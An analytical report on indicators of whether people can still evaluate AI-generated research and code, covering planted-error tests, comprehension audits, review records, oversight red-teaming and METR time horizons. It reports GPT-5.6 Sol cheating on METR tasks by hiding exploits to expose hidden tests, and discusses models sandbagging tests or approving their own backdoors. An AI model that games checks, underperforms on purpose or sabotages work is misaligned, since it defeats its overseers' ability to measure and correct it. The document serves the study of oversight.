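Critique models have improved quickly. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. On code from two large private projects, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

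Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure includes every bug that either people or the AI caught, which would be right only if programmers acted on every correct AI comment. It is not based on observing people use the tool. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert programmers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. An AI developer whose commitment relies on assisted evaluation therefore has to measure what people decide after reading the AI's comments.

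### The errors nobody thinks to plant

Planted errors test only for the kinds of error the assessor can think of. In Dong's test on scientific reports, a program checked that every number in a report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. An assessor who had planted only disagreements would have given the program a perfect score. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of the 25 consistent fabrications, but someone still had to think of creating them to test it.

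Known answers are unavailable in the case that matters most, when AI produces research that no expert can evaluate. Such research has no answer key, and nobody can mark the results of a sandwiching test on it. Some experts already depend on AI to reach a verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of scientific papers. One wrote that the AI seemed to be correct about some code, but that they could not be certain without having read all of it. Another used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's finding. That may have been sensible, but a verdict reached with AI's help is no longer an independent standard for judging AI.

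An AI system could devise errors that people would not think of. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, so the assessor can have a known answer even if no reviewer could find the error. In Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, the attacking model had to supply an input that triggered the backdoor, which proved that the backdoor worked. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test called oversight red-teaming, in which a developer tells an AI to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a sandbox that copies the developer's normal research process. The developer then reports the percentage of attempts its oversight catches. Bodkin and colleagues object that this test, as described, mainly measures automated oversight rather than human understanding. A developer could partly answer this objection by sending the sabotaged work through ordinary human review.

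Using AI to plant errors extends the range of a test but does not remove the limit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to sabotage work may behave differently from one that does so unprompted. A model that wanted to get defects past reviewers later could also withhold its best methods from the test. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors an assessor could think of, they will probably miss many that the assessor did not think of, and the developer has good grounds to stop. A catch rate of 95% shows only that reviewers are good at catching the kinds of error that were planted.

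### When the answer key is wrong

Assessors also make mistakes about answers they believe they know. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that its makers selected through an earlier review. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working solutions that were not written in a particular way.

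Other benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark, are broken, and warns that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

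A faulty answer key distorts the indicator in both directions. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a reviewer who judges everything correctly will score only 90%. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the key will score too high. Dong also found that some of the AI reviewer's apparent false alarms, on items meant to contain no defects, were real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

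The way a developer looks for faults in the answer key can also bias the result. OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, which is a reasonable way to find tests that reject good solutions. But if a developer responds to a bad score by checking only the items its reviewers got wrong, every correction will raise the score. An assessor should instead check a random sample of all the items before the test. If the sample is small, the estimate will still be uncertain. Yang and colleagues examined 40 of their bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 97% for the share of valid bugs.

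### How a developer could inflate its score

A developer that wants to stay above its failure level can raise its reviewers' score without improving their work. Most of the ways to do this leave evidence that an outsider can find if they see more than the final percentage.

| What the developer does | How it would show | What counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Plants easy errors | Reviewers catch nearly all planted errors but miss defects that come to light later | An outside assessor writes the errors and reports results by difficulty |
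| Warns reviewers that a test is under way | They spend longer on each change and raise more false alarms during the test | The assessor plants errors throughout the year, on dates the developer doesn't know |
| Tests only its best reviewers | The people tested approve little of the ordinary work | The assessor draws names at random from recent approvals, in proportion to the work each person approves |
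| Lets reviewers learn the known answers | They do much better on old questions than on new ones | The assessor uses fresh questions and retires old ones |
| Chooses knowledgeable "non-experts" for a sandwiching test | They already score well without the model | The assessor reports scores for the non-experts alone, the model alone, both together and the experts |
| Declares missed errors invalid afterwards | Most of the exclusions raise the score | The assessor settles which errors are valid before reviewers see them |

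The choice of errors can greatly affect the detection rate. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted bugs in short Python functions and had AI systems review them. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days. In a test of bugs that required such specialist knowledge, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. A developer could therefore get almost any score by choosing which bugs to plant. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the choice of reviewers matters too.

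A developer can also cheat by repeating an honest test. A team with a true detection rate of 70% has about a one-in-four chance of reaching a 75% pass mark on 60 planted errors. If the developer runs four such tests and publishes only the best result, its chance of reporting a pass rises to about two in three. Chan and colleagues expect some selective reporting, since the organisations that choose to share their detection rates may be those with strong ones. The assessor can prevent selective reporting by registering each test before it begins and publishing every result, including results from tests the developer stopped early.

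## Indicators based on reviewers' understanding and review records

Tests with planted errors and known answers need an assessor who knows what is wrong with the work. An assessor without an answer key can still test whether the people who approved the work can explain it, or search their review records for signs of how closely they checked it. These measures are less direct, since someone can understand a piece of code and still miss a defect in it.

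### What happens in a comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who may not use AI to answer. An audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution is defined by its purpose rather than its size, so it can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, including the parts that AI did.

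The auditors work inside the company for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Bodkin and colleagues think the second level would give auditors enough access. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers comment less. They study the code and decision records before they contact the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but they must do the analysis and answer the questions themselves. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

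How much the contributors have to know depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions | Thorough answers, including how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

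At least one person present must be able to answer questions on each important point, so a team can divide the knowledge among its members. The lowest tier makes the audit feasible, because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. But it also lets a team pass without being able to say whether its model is safe.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A gap in a less important area usually leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it, while a single critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problems. The pause stays in force during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must roll back the affected releases.

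Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two fictional cases, which they wrote with the help of an AI model. The first describes a team that fails its audit. The team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the tool leaves out any test run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version that never finished its tests could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has.

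In the second case, an engineer reran a test after a strange result, reported only the second run and never found the cause. When questioned, he admits he can't justify leaving out the first run. He passes because he understands what he did and can see the weakness once the auditor points it out. Bodkin and colleagues want the grade to measure only understanding, partly so that staff have no reason to hide mistakes. Work can therefore pass a comprehension audit and still be wrong, so a developer can't use audit grades in place of a detection rate.

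### How many audits a developer needs

If a share *q* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits are needed:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
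| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest budget. That is enough to detect a problem in a company where a quarter of the work would fail an audit, but far too few to measure how large the problem is. If four of the 17 audited contributions failed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of failing work would run from about 10% to 47%. If none failed, the true share could still be as high as 18%.

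The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every case of poor understanding they examine. If they recognised only 60% of these cases, a company where 25% of contributions should fail would appear to have a failure rate of 15%, and it would take 29 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

A single failed audit is a poor choice of failure level for the whole company. Even if only 2% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 29% chance of finding at least one failure, so a well-run developer would have to stop about once a year. The proposal avoids this by limiting the first pause to work that depends on the failed contribution. It leaves the details of escalation, including how many failures count as a pattern, to each developer's safety framework. A developer that wanted to use audits as the indicator in a commitment would have to set that number.

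No frontier developer has tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors and no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and access. One of their criteria for success is that auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the pilot could not show whether there were none or the auditors had missed them. One way to find out would be to have some staff defend work they had no part in, without telling the auditors which staff, and see whether they got lower grades.

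### Cramming before the examination

The obvious way to cheat is to study the work after the notice arrives. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice leaves little time to study, that auditors can follow up any answer that sounds rehearsed, and that individuals have less reason to cheat if the company is not allowed to punish them for failing. Contributors also have to say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, and auditors can compare the answers with records made during the work. Someone who has crammed may be able to explain the current code but not why the team abandoned an earlier version, and the decision log may be empty.

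These defences seem reasonable, but nobody has tested how much a competent engineer can learn in two days with an AI tutor. Cramming may also give the team a real understanding of the contribution under audit while making that contribution unrepresentative of everything else the team approved. If staff instead respond to the threat of an audit by keeping up with all their work, the audits have achieved their purpose. Bodkin and colleagues expect some of this, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

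A company could also send its best explainers to the meeting. The proposal lets auditors compare the attendee list with the history of the work, disregard anyone who had no role in the work and summon people who did. If an expert has left, the remaining staff get a fixed period, perhaps two months for an important system, to regain the missing knowledge before they can build further on that person's work.

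### What staff say about reading code

Some staff at AI companies have said publicly that they no longer follow the work they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee as saying that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, where people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

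These are individual remarks, some from social media, and people who still read every line have less reason to post about it. But the remarks fit with randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, also cited by Bodkin and colleagues, in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

### The study of public code repositories

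To get a broader measure, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared pull requests from October 2025 to June 2026 with those from the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer or agent submits for others to review and merge. The sample contained 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The researchers identified AI use from traces such as a tool's signature. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had such traces, but the true share involving AI is higher because many tools leave none.

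By June 2026, people were leaving 1.44 comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests, which is 36% of the rate in early 2024. On other pull requests they left 1.82, or 46% of the earlier rate. These figures cover only pull requests that at least one person had reviewed, and leave out accounts that submit very large numbers of them. The study's monthly data also make it possible to work out what happened to the average pull request:

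| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | about 370 | about 600 | about 770 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | about 1.45 | about 1.10 | about 1.11 |

Most of the fall in comments per line therefore comes from pull requests getting longer. Reviewers still left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, even though it contained much more code, as one would expect if they were paying less attention. But the line counts include automatically generated files and copied-in libraries, which reviewers seldom comment on. If AI tools add more of these, the rate per line will fall even if reviewers are as careful as before.

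The proportion of pull requests that anyone reviewed changed less, staying at roughly 80% for work with no trace of AI. The exception was 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from newer projects.

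Comments are weak evidence of what a reviewer understood. A reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to add, discuss it in person, or leave the small points to an AI reviewer. Frontier developers may also review their private code either more or less carefully than public projects review theirs. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", and say that there is no clear threshold in such records below which understanding has degraded.

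A developer could easily inflate the figures if a commitment depended on them. Reviewers could meet a minimum of two comments per thousand lines by questioning variable names or pasting in AI-written comments. An assessor might notice that few of the comments led to changes in the code, or that they arrived too soon for anyone to have read it. A developer could also make AI-written work look human. Squash merging, a common practice that combines several edits into one, can erase the traces that the study relied on. An assessor would then see little AI-written code even if the company's agents were running all day.

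Bodkin and colleagues respond by using these records only to choose what to audit. They suggest tracking other signs, such as how often staff inspect an agent's work or question it, and using audit results to check whether any of these signs predict poor understanding. In their fictional case, the review records looked fine until the auditor asked a second question.

#### Time spent and approvals given

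Review times and approval rates could provide an earlier warning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop disagreeing with the agent or asking for more information when the stakes rise. Suppose reviewers used to spend 20 minutes on each change and approve 95% of changes, and now spend eight minutes and still approve 95%. They may have stopped reading, or the changes may have become simpler and better. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, because careful reviewers should still catch them.

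Reviewers who know that someone is timing them can leave a change open on the screen while they do something else, or reject a few harmless changes. The paper acknowledges that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law and are also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. It leaves open how best to apply them.

### Simulated sabotage

In the oversight red-teaming that Chan and colleagues propose, an AI is told to sabotage research in a sandbox to test whether the developer's checks could catch deliberate subversion. The developer needs a model prompted or trained to misbehave, and software that logs what the model tried and what the checks caught. The developer then reports the share of attempts caught, overall and for each type of task. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate. They note that the result shows what oversight can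 do in an experiment, and that staff may catch less in ordinary work.

The overall percentage of attempts caught can hide a failure of human evaluation. Suppose automated monitors stop 85 of 100 attempts, and human reviewers catch three of the 15 that get through. The developer can truthfully report that it caught 88%, even though its reviewers missed 12 of the 15 attempts they saw. Those 15 are probably the hardest to catch, so comparing the reviewers with the monitors this way is a little unfair to the reviewers. A fairer test would send a random share of the attempts straight to them.

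A developer could improve its result by choosing crude forms of sabotage, or by running stricter monitors in the sandbox than in its real systems. An assessor can detect stricter monitors by comparing the two sets, and crude sabotage by looking at the attempts. That requires the detailed results, which Chan and colleagues consider more sensitive because they could show an attacker what works. They suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with a limited group, such as outside auditors or government officials.

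### Learning from defects that came to light later

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey in which managers at US technology companies rated AI-generated code above their own staff's. According to the survey, AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in use as human code reviewed by colleagues. New Relic, which ran the survey, sells software for monitoring programs in use, so it benefits from this conclusion. Still, a defect retrospective should reveal this gap between how code looks in review and how it behaves afterwards.

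In a retrospective, a developer takes a random sample of AI-generated work and traces what happened to it. Chan and colleagues would include pull requests, experiment analyses and logs of training-run monitoring. For each item, the developer records what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects, with their severity and the stage at which they were found. The evidence comes from real defects rather than artificial ones.

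The main drawback is delay. Suppose 100 serious defects escape review with each of two models, and teams find 20 of them within a month and 60 within six months. If the developer counts defects when the older model's work is six months old and the newer model's is one month old, it will count 60 for the older model and 20 for the newer one. Review will seem to have improved greatly, although it is no better. The developer should compare the two models when their work is the same age. Bodkin and colleagues' repository study similarly counted only reviews and merges within eight weeks of submission.

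A developer can make its record look better by labelling AI-written code as human, describing a quick glance as a full review, downgrading a serious defect to a minor one, or no longer looking for defects. An assessor should be suspicious if the share of code labelled as AI-written falls while the use of agents rises, or if the developer often lowers its initial severity ratings for defects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies may define defects and reviews differently, and that much work is partly human and partly AI-written. They point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, a maker of coding tools. The standard would make honest records more consistent, but it would still rely on companies to apply the labels.

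Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives are backward-looking and don't define a clear point at which a developer must stop. A commitment could define that point, but the results would still come late, so a retrospective works better as a check on faster indicators, such as the detection rate for planted errors.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the code if AI can review it

Some people doubt that human understanding is worth measuring. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) gives up his earlier advice to review every line of AI-generated code. He now thinks that agents can do most of the review for some changes, and that careful human reading is not always the best method. Yang and colleagues' finding that people did worse than AI reviewers on severe bugs gives him some support. If an AI reviewer catches 90% of serious defects and people who understand the code catch 50%,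 requiring those people to study every change could slow the work and add little safety.

Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that the systems monitoring AI are also code, which someone must understand if others are to rely on it. They would require human oversight until a developer can present a strong safety case for doing without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* responds to the related claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. It argues that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

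Both sides, including Osmani, want a person to own the decision to ship each change, but they disagree about what that person has to know. Someone who hasn't read the code can reasonably rely on an AI reviewer if they know, from a test that didn't depend on the same AI, how often it misses defects of the relevant kind. Planted errors can provide such a figure for ordinary bugs.

Sabotage is a harder case, especially when one copy of a model reviews another's work, as roon describes. A model that tried to put a backdoor in the code might also approve it as the reviewer. A developer could therefore allow AI review for the kinds of defect where it has measured the reviewer's detection rate, and concentrate its comprehension audits on the training code and the review system. The staff who run the AI reviewer would then have to explain to an auditor what it tends to miss and how they know.

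## Indicators based on the AI's capability

A capability proxy measures what the AI can do, as a substitute for directly measuring whether people can evaluate it. It can give a developer earlier warning than tests of the developer's reviewers. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the measurement, and if scores have risen steadily, the developer can estimate when they will reach a given level.

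Suppose a developer's reviewers caught 92% of planted defects when its best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, 89% at four hours and 86% at eight. Their catch rate falls three percentage points each time the task length doubles. If that continues, it will reach the 80% minimum at 32 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, the developer has eight months to train its reviewers, improve their tools or prepare to stop.

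This forecast depends on four conditions. Whatever makes tasks harder for the AI must also make its output harder for people to check. The reviewers, their tools and their deadlines must stay roughly the same, since a better tool could move the point of failure from 32 hours to 100. The decline must continue at the same rate, which it wouldn't if oversight collapses suddenly, as Lin and colleagues expect. Finally, the AI's score must be accurate, because if the model that scored eight hours could really manage 32, the eight months of warning have already passed.

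### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known proxy is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

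According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation goes like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
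4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is:

*P*(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at eight hours and *β* at 1, the model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, not how long the AI works, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

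The horizon in this formula also depends on the human times. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, the horizon would double with no change in the model. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone doing the same work in their job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the times come from a very small and biased sample of people. An error that changed all the times by the same factor wouldn't affect the doubling time, but it would shift any limit that a developer had stated in hours.

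The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* speculates that Anthropic's models did poorly on some tasks of two to four hours because the company avoided training them on cybersecurity. If so, a training decision lowered the horizon for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability to review the work. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This supports the broad trend, but the intervals are too wide to show whether a model has passed a precise limit.

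### Long tasks that are easy to check

METR chooses well-specified tasks that a computer can score. An engineer might need a week to make a program run twice as fast without changing its output, but a computer can time the new version and compare the outputs in minutes. A model that learns to do such work raises its horizon without making human evaluation any harder. Short tasks can be harder for people to evaluate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people approved defective functions after an average of less than six minutes.

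In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Some work that passes the tests therefore has the kind of faults reviewers are supposed to catch, and the time horizon can't show whether they would.

A time horizon also leaves out the volume of work. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could easily be divided among many people or agents. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but somebody still has to check 1,000 answers. A developer that runs ten times as many agents can overwhelm its reviewers even if the time horizon stays the same.

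Horizons and the difficulty of review are still likely to be related. Longer tasks tend to produce more code and more decisions for a reviewer to follow, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. A large rise in the horizon is a good reason to test reviewers again, but it can't show how well they will perform.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

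The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

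Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. A model that finds ways to pass a check without doing the work is harder to supervise, yet under METR's standard method, more detected cheating gives it a shorter horizon and so puts it further from the limit in a commitment about human evaluation. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

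The measurement relies on human evaluation. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. If cheating goes undetected, the run counts as a success and lengthens the measured horizon. A developer with an upper limit on the horizon would then stop too early. That is safer than stopping too late, but nobody would know how much too early it was.

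METR had no usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but a commitment based only on the time horizon could not have been applied to this model.

### The ceiling, and what METR added in November

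Apart from the problem of cheating, METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both enough tasks the model completes and enough it fails. If a suite contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, solving one more would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

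The estimates had become noisy before they reached the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A developer that had promised to act at 24 hours could have used that result to argue either that it had plenty of time or that it might already be too late.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

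The new tasks deal with part of the criticism that METR only tests work that is easy to check. But METR's staff had to decide which of the models' evaluations were useful, and a computer can't do that. A capability proxy is easy to run and repeat as long as a machine can confirm the answers to its tasks. When some tasks need expert judgement, the proxy depends on the same human ability whose failure it is supposed to predict. For now this seems manageable, because the models' evaluations were poor enough for METR's staff to reject. But staff would find it harder to score proposals that were better than their own.

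### How much of the research Claude leads

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies. Its R&D Automation Index is an attempt to provide such evidence. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and Claude had reached this level for 26% of the work by August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

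The index is closer to human evaluation than a time horizon is, because it describes real work and people's role in it. When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, a person who used to direct the steps now supervises and approves the result. But the index doesn't measure how well people review the work. Two companies could both report 26% even if reviewers at one caught 90% of serious defects and reviewers at the other caught 40%.

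The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. It is hard to tell "close direction" from "supervision" in a chat log. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so if the models rated a tenth of that work one level too low, Claude actually led more than 32% of the total.

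The share of tasks that AI leads can depend as much on how a company divides up its work. Suppose a company records 100 tasks of equal weight and AI leads 26 of them. If it splits each of those 26 into two, AI leads 52 of 126, or 41%. If it instead combines them in pairs, AI leads 13 of 87, or 15%. A developer with a limit on this share could stay below it by reorganising its records. The commitment would have to set a fixed unit of work and require the developer to give an outsider a sample of the ratings to check.

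Anthropic published some figures about oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000, went to people. This ratio shows how much Anthropic relies on AI to decide what people see, but not how carefully staff review ordinary code, because the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour.

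Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures of automation, because none tracks it perfectly. Two of their suggestions, how researchers spend their time and how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, would help interpret Anthropic's index. If the share that Claude leads kept rising while staff spent no more time on review, the company would have a stronger reason to test its reviewers. Each company currently chooses what to report. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the coverage as incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider requiring standard reports.

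### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates research. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it causes a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

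The threshold doesn't mention reviewers, but crossing it would give them less time to understand each new generation of models. OpenAI's example of a fivefold acceleration is one generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. The same number of reviewers would have a fifth of the time, although AI tools might make up for some of the loss.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, argues that the threshold comes too late, that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has reached it, and that nobody can measure it. If "several months" means six, as the post assumes, research at five times the normal speed would make 30 months of progress before the threshold takes effect, which the post rounds up to about three years. The real figure would probably be higher, since research would speed up twofold and then threefold before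 reaching fivefold. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman researcher, also comes too late to give much warning. These are strong objections to using the threshold as an alarm.

The complaint about self-certification has become less accurate. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every category of risk except self-improvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave its own opinion that the model did not reach the Critical level. But OpenAI still makes the official determination, and METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its text. METR did not change any conclusions because of this, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

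OpenAI doesn't say what counts as a generational improvement, how to compare progress between releases, or how long "several months" is. The post concludes that the threshold is "hardly falsifiable". METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests that this is slightly overstated. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR had 11 weeks of access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was an acceleration of about twofold, plausibly between 1.3 and 3. If a fivefold estimate were uncertain in the same proportion, it would range from about 3 to 7.5, so an investigator could tell a fivefold acceleration from none, but not from a fourfold one.

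The Anthropic figures also show how the choice of data affects estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate was 1.7 and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

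### A two-month limit in its place

The post proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body decide when this has happened. The threshold is two months because a good researcher might need that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The post says that the number is somewhat arbitrary and that having a concrete commitment matters more. The proposal improves on OpenAI's threshold in timing, self-certification and measurement, but it has its own problems.

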